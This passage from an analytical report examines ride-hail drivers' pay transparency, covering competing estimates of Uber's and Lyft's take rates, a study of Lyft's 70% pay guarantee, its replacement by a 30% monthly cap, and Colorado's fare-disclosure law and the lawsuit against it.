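| Calacci and colleagues | 45 in Colorado, 2017 to 2024 | 30% | Excludes rides on which Uber lost money |
| Binns and colleagues | British drivers, after dynamic pricing | 25% mean, 29% median | Includes those rides |
| Consumer Reports | Union-affiliated drivers in Portland, 2026 | 43% to 49.5% | Includes insurance; almost no pickup distance |
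| Sherman, as reported by Sellers | Three in Florida and Texas, 2026 | Over 50% in many cities | Includes insurance; tiny sample |
| Uber | United States, 2026 | About 20% | Excludes insurance |

Different definitions explain much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. In the Colorado data, Uber's share fell to about 24% in 2024, while Sherman found that it had risen to 42% by the end of that year. The drivers, cities and methods all differ, so outsiders can't tell which result is more typical. A full set of ride records with a separate column for insurance would let them apply one formula to every city.

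### Reports from campaigns and companies

Campaign groups also publish figures on drivers' pay. The workers' rights group NELP (2025) reports that average weekly earnings fell from $531 to $513 for Uber drivers and from $370 to $318 for Lyft drivers between 2023 and 2024. Like New York's weekly figures, these are hard to interpret without the drivers' hours. Companies also commission research, such as HR&Advisors' *Uber Rideshare Driver Earnings and Benchmarking Study* (2025), which estimated drivers' net earnings in three cities for Uber, partly from Uber's own data. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation without that data.

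Campaign surveys can still help identify what to test. In a survey by PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, 73% of drivers who had declined low fares said the app then sent them fewer rides or only more low fares, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A third said that offers slowed down when they were close to earning a bonus. Uber disputes the report's claims. The drivers may be right about the bonuses, or they may just remember slow periods better when a bonus was at stake.

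Offer records could show whether a platform sends fewer offers to drivers who are close to earning a bonus. An analyst would compare offers per hour for drivers who had completed 28 or 29 of the 30 rides in a quest with those for drivers who had no quest. Both groups should have similar scores and be waiting in the same area at the same time. If the drivers close to a bonus received 2.0 offers an hour and the others 3.0, and the gap appeared only over the last few rides, the platform would need to explain it.

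## What disclosure has changed for drivers

Disclosure could help drivers understand past decisions, plan their work or earn more, and it may achieve one of these without the others. For example, a driver may learn from offer records that the app sends fewer rides near the end of a quest and still earn no more the following week. The best evidence so far is about hours and pay, and it comes from Lyft, which in 2024 began showing drivers how it divided each fare and, at the same time, promised them a minimum share.

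### Measuring explainability and predictability

A regulator can measure explainability by sampling decisions, asking the affected drivers for the main reason behind each one, and checking their answers against the platform's records.

**explainability = answers that the records confirm ÷ decisions in the sample**

Suppose the regulator asks 200 drivers why their offers fell last month. If 120 name a reason and 70 of those reasons match the records, explainability is 35% (70 of 200). Some of the 70 drivers will have guessed, so the regulator should ask the same question before and after a new disclosure. It should also count how many drivers got the platform to confirm the reason, since a driver who is right but has no proof will struggle to contest the decision.

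To measure predictability, the regulator could ask drivers every Sunday how many hours they plan to work in the coming week and what they expect to earn.

**forecast error = sum of the weekly misses ÷ total pay**

If a driver plans to work 40 hours a week for four weeks and expects to earn $800 each week, but earns $700, $900, $760 and $640, the weekly gaps between expected and actual pay add up to $400. That is an error of 13% of the $3,000 earned. But the driver may have worked only 32 hours in the last week because a child was ill. At the expected hourly rate, those hours would have paid $640, exactly what the driver earned, so correcting for hours worked reduces the error to 8%.

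The regulator should compare drivers' forecasts of their hourly pay with a simple rule, such as assuming that next week's pay will equal the average of the past four weeks. If drivers who study an archive of surges can't forecast more accurately than the rule, the archive isn't helping them plan.

Pay needs its own measure, because a driver who reliably earns $9 an hour can forecast it perfectly.

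### Lyft's 70% guarantee

Before February 2024, a Lyft driver's weekly summary gave the passengers' total payments and the driver's total earnings, but drivers could not see what any one passenger had paid. On 6 February, Lyft began showing drivers in its larger markets how it divided each payment between the driver, Lyft and external fees such as insurance and taxes. It also guaranteed these drivers at least 70% of each week's passenger payments after those fees. If passengers paid $1,000 and external fees took $250, the driver was due at least $525 of the remaining $750, so Lyft would pay a driver who had earned $500 another $25.

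Lyft had a commercial reason to do this. Unsteady incomes and opaque pay could make it hard to recruit and keep drivers, according to Axios' *Lyft promises cash payments for some drivers* (2024). In the Star Tribune's *Twin Cities Lyft drivers hopeful but wary of company’s new pay structure*, Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, said that drivers already received about 88% of payments after external fees on average, but that about 15% of drivers received less than 70% in any given week.

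Lyft extended the changes to the whole country three months later. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) compares Lyft's Los Angeles market during those three months with two neighbouring markets that did not yet have the changes. Lyft supplied data on about 47 million rides but did not pay for the research. Drivers joined the scheme when they first ended a trip in the Los Angeles market, and it covered all their later trips, wherever they drove. Of the 75,482 drivers in the data, 45,205 joined during the three months.

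The researchers compared the drivers who joined with others in four ways. The percentages below come from converting the paper's coefficients.

| Compared with | Drivers in the sample | Weekly hours | Weekly trips | Hourly earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar drivers who had not yet joined | 55,219 | +33% | +46% | +75% |
| Drivers working just outside the Los Angeles boundary | 9,040 | +19% | +26% | +35% |
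| The same drivers a year earlier | 5,055 | +22% | +33% | +67% |
| The same drivers a year earlier, if they had worked only in Los Angeles | 1,335 | +8.6% | +13% | +18% |

(The paper's text gives 34.8% and 80.6% as the highest figures for trips and hourly earnings, which don't match its own coefficients.)

All four comparisons suggest that drivers worked more for Lyft, but the 33% increase in hours is probably too high. Drivers joined by completing a trip, so they all worked in the week they joined. The drivers they were compared with had all worked in Los Angeles before, but not since the scheme began, and some had presumably stopped driving. Adjusting for how much each driver had worked beforehand doesn't remove this bias. The bias is smaller in the boundary comparison, where both groups completed a trip in the same week. The 8.6% is the safest figure to quote, although it comes from only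 1,335 drivers and depends on adjusting fairly for changes in demand between the two years.

### Did drivers earn more per hour?

The figures for hourly earnings are harder to trust. The researchers apparently recorded a week without driving as a week at $0 an hour. The average utilisation rate in their weekly data is 34%, even though drivers had passengers for 73% of all working time. Average hourly earnings can therefore rise when drivers work more weeks, even if their hourly pay stays the same. A driver who earns $33 an hour and works five weeks out of ten averages $16.50 over the ten weeks. If the same driver works six weeks, the average rises 20% to $19.80.

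Lyft's records also did not show when drivers became available, so Li and colleagues left out waiting and counted working time from accepting a ride to dropping off the passenger. If more drivers logged in and each waited longer between rides, pay per logged-in hour could have fallen while pay per hour of counted working time rose.

Some of the extra hours may have come from Uber. If a driver moves ten hours a week from Uber to Lyft, Lyft's data will show ten more hours of work, even though the driver's total hours haven't changed. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who use several apps responded more strongly, which fits this explanation. The study is therefore good evidence that drivers liked Lyft's offer, but weaker evidence that it raised their incomes.

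Passengers seem to have benefited a little. They opened the app about 3% more often in Los Angeles than in the neighbouring markets, and waits in the busiest areas fell by about 3%. Lyft's revenue per working hour rose by at least 10.5%, though this figure may have the same problem with idle weeks. The researchers call the result a "win-win-win". Drivers also became slightly more concentrated in busy areas, so passengers elsewhere may have gained less.

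### Was it the guarantee or the information?

Lyft introduced the guarantee and greater transparency at the same time, so Li and colleagues looked for drivers to whom the guarantee should have mattered less. They identified 7,232 who had received more than 70% of their passengers' payments in every week before the change. These drivers increased their hours by 30.7%, compared with 41.7% for the other 47,987, who had fallen below 70% at least once. The researchers conclude that both changes had an effect, and suggest that the small difference might mean that transparency mattered more.

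That goes too far, because drivers who had always received more than 70% also got the guarantee and could value it as insurance against a bad week. The researchers found that drivers whose hourly pay had been steady increased their hours by 38%, while those whose pay had varied most showed no clear increase. They think that drivers with steady pay care more about certainty and that the guarantee reassured them, though they admit that using steady pay to identify drivers who value certainty is "a little tenuous". If they are right, the 30.7% includes the effect of reassurance as well as that of information, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

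Drivers' choice of rides also doesn't show whether the breakdowns changed their behavior. After joining, they took a 17% larger share of their trips from busy areas and a 7% larger share at peak times. They may have learned from the breakdowns which rides paid best, but a guaranteed share of the price also makes expensive rides more attractive, even to drivers who never read a breakdown.

Lyft could have separated the effect of the breakdown from that of the guarantee by giving some randomly chosen drivers only the breakdown. It could also have asked drivers to forecast their pay. The study measures what drivers did, so it can't show whether they understood Lyft's decisions any better.

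### How Lyft changed its promise

In a February 2026 paper, Li and colleagues suggest that guarantees by platforms could replace minimum pay laws. In April, Lyft announced that it would end its weekly guarantee.

Since 1 May 2026, Lyft has instead promised to keep no more than 30% of what a driver's passengers pay in a month, according to Lyft's *An update for drivers* (2026). The 30% applies to the whole payment, before external fees, whereas the old promise gave drivers at least 70% of what remained after those fees. Suppose passengers pay $1,000, of which $220 goes on insurance, taxes and government fees and $30 on card processing. Under the old promise, Lyft apparently deducted all $250 first, so the driver was due at least 70% of $750, or $525. Under the new one, Lyft may keep $300, out of which it covers card processing, and the driver is due at least $480 after the other $220 in fees.

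Averaging over a month also lets a good week offset a bad one. Lyft says a monthly average is more accurate, that its fee averages about 14%, and that drivers who rarely received top-ups won't see major changes. The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft’s 30% Fee Cap* objects that a cap so far above the average will rarely pay out, and that drivers still can't check the external fees or predict their earnings during a shift.

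Lyft could make this change with two weeks' notice because the guarantee was voluntary. A legislature can also weaken a minimum pay law, but a company can't do so on its own.

### Colorado since February 2025

Colorado could have provided the missing test of transparency alone, because Uber's drivers there have received clearer information about pay since February 2025 without any guaranteed share. A researcher could compare them with Uber's drivers in neighbouring states, but would need data from Uber or from drivers' own records. The companies' filings to the state cover only January 2026 onwards, so they contain no figures from before the disclosures.

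There appear to be no published evaluations of the disclosures, and no published counts of complaints or penalties. The available evidence comes mainly from a lawsuit, a journalist's test ride and a few drivers.

Uber sued three weeks before the rules took effect, arguing that the state was forcing it to tell passengers, in essence, "You take too much money". A federal judge refused to block the law on 31 January 2025, according to Colorado Politics' *Federal judge rejects Uber’s challenge, lets rideshare disclosure law take effect* (2025). He noted that Uber had taken part in the legislative process for over a year without raising this objection, and that private citizens could enforce the law even if he stopped the officials Uber had sued. He did not make a final ruling on whether the law violated Uber's freedom of speech. Uber and the state settled in November 2025 without disclosing the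 terms, as Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025) reported.

Uber and Lyft both changed their apps. Lyft's changes added almost no difficulty, but Uber's went less smoothly. For Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks*, a journalist took an Uber ride and waited five minutes afterwards for a fare screen that never loaded, though an email with the same information and a tipping link had arrived within a minute of the ride's end. Elliott Awatt, an Uber driver and union member, said his own screens loaded quickly.

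**Tips.** Uber stopped letting passengers tip during the ride. It said the law required it to show them the driver's pay first, and that the fare wasn't final until the ride ended. It warned drivers that they would lose millions of dollars a year. But guidance from the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics, updated three days after Uber moved to drop its case, allows tipping during or even before a ride as long as the passenger sees the expected amounts.

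Uber's warning about late tipping was plausible. Tips fell significantly when DoorDash and Uber moved the tipping screen in New York's food delivery apps until after checkout, according to SDNY Blog. A similar drop in ride-hailing would result from the timing of the tip request, not from what passengers learn about drivers' pay. Awatt reported that his tips were the same as before or higher, and thought that informed passengers tip better. One driver's tips can't show whether tips changed overall, but Uber could show this by publishing average tips per ride before and after the change.

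Uber also withdrew priority support, premium support, extra uses of the destination filter and a feature that let drivers choose a district of Denver to work in. It said this was a consequence of the law. Drivers had needed a high acceptance rate to choose a district. Colorado no longer allows that condition, but Uber could have dropped it and kept the feature. Awatt called the withdrawal retaliation. Uber did not tell Westword which parts of the law required the changes.

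**Enforcement.** The state expected complaints under the law to create little work, and budgeted 0.3 of a full-time post, or about 12 hours a week, to investigate them (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Colorado Legislative Council Staff expect little money from fines, because state law encourages the labour division to waive most of them once a company complies (*HB 26-1273 Fiscal Note*, 2026). Waiving fines makes sense for a brief fault in an app. But without published figures on complaints, drivers can't tell whether companies are complying or the division lacks the time to investigate.

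The disclosures do seem to have spared drivers from having to prove to passengers how much of the fare they receive. Before the law passed, a driver told legislators about a passenger who angrily blamed the driver for a fare of about $75. The driver had received only about a third of it and had to prove this at the end of the ride. The app now shows passengers both the fare and the driver's share.

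Disclosure doesn't explain why a driver received a third of the fare. Jaron Daughtry, who had driven for Lyft on and off for more than seven years, told a Colorado Senate committee about repeated attempts to verify the percentages Lyft charged. Daughtry reported finding "no logical pattern" and getting only evasive answers from Lyft's support staff (Daughtry, 2026, *HB26-1273 Transp Network Co Maximum Percent Fare Retention*). It is unclear from the testimony whether this happened before or after the disclosures began. Either way, a driver who knows that a platform kept 20% of one fare and 50% of the next can calculate the difference but may still not know the reason for it.

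### Is transparency enough?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that seeing inside a system does not hold anyone to account if the people who see it have no power to change it. Colorado's experience partly supports this. A driver there who objects to the platform's share of a fare can complain about a missing disclosure screen, but not about the share itself, because the law sets no limit on it.

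Some critics call such disclosure "transparency washing". The charge doesn't fit Lyft's guarantee, which obliged the company to pay drivers who fell below 70%. It fits the 2026 cap better, because Lyft presented the cap as a gain in clarity even though it can lower the guaranteed minimum. The charge is hard to sustain in Colorado, where a company sued to prevent disclosure, which it probably wouldn't have done if it saw the disclosure as good publicity.

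Another objection is that drivers already have too much to read at the wheel. Uber warned its Colorado drivers that a "text-heavy rating screen" would distract them. Westword's journalist found the passenger's screens clean and easy to understand, and Awatt had the same impression of the driver's screens, but neither measured distraction. Figures on crashes shortly after a drop-off would be better evidence. The objection applies only to screens, since nobody has to read a monthly summary or a public report while driving.

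Supporters reply that data give power to people who had none. Princeton CITP says public data provide a basis for research, campaigns for fair pay, and new policies. It also wants drivers to be able to contest automated decisions without fear of retaliation, which in effect concedes that data alone are not enough.

Competition gives drivers some power without any new law. Nagaraj Rao and colleagues cite food labels and company accounts as precedents for transparency reports. Those disclosures work partly because shoppers can choose another product and investors can sell their shares. Drivers can likewise switch apps, and the Lyft study suggests that many did when one company made a better offer. Switching helps less if both companies pay badly, and it isn't possible if a city has only one app.

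The case for data is stronger in litigation. The collective claim against Uber relies on pay estimates based on drivers' own records, though no court has yet accepted them. Uber was slow to comply with the Amsterdam rulings against it, which suggests that a right to information also needs a penalty for non-compliance.

Pay floors need data even more. New York could not calculate its minimum without the companies' figures on waiting time. Colorado legislators proposed a cap with much less data. A year after the disclosures began, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1273* (2026) still cited "anecdotal reports" that platforms kept 60% or 70% of some fares. Thousands of drivers had exact figures on their phones, but nobody had combined them for the legislature. The treasurer of a drivers' co-operative estimated that the cap would bring drivers $22 million a year, according to TSS Colorado.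 Ride records could help check that estimate, but not Uber's warning that higher prices would drive passengers away, because past fares cannot fully show how passengers would respond.

The evidence on bargaining is the weakest. The Colorado drivers' union used FairFare's data to help decide what to demand, but independent contractors in the United States generally can't compel a company to negotiate. The union took its demands to the legislature instead, and won the disclosures in 2024 but lost the cap in 2026.
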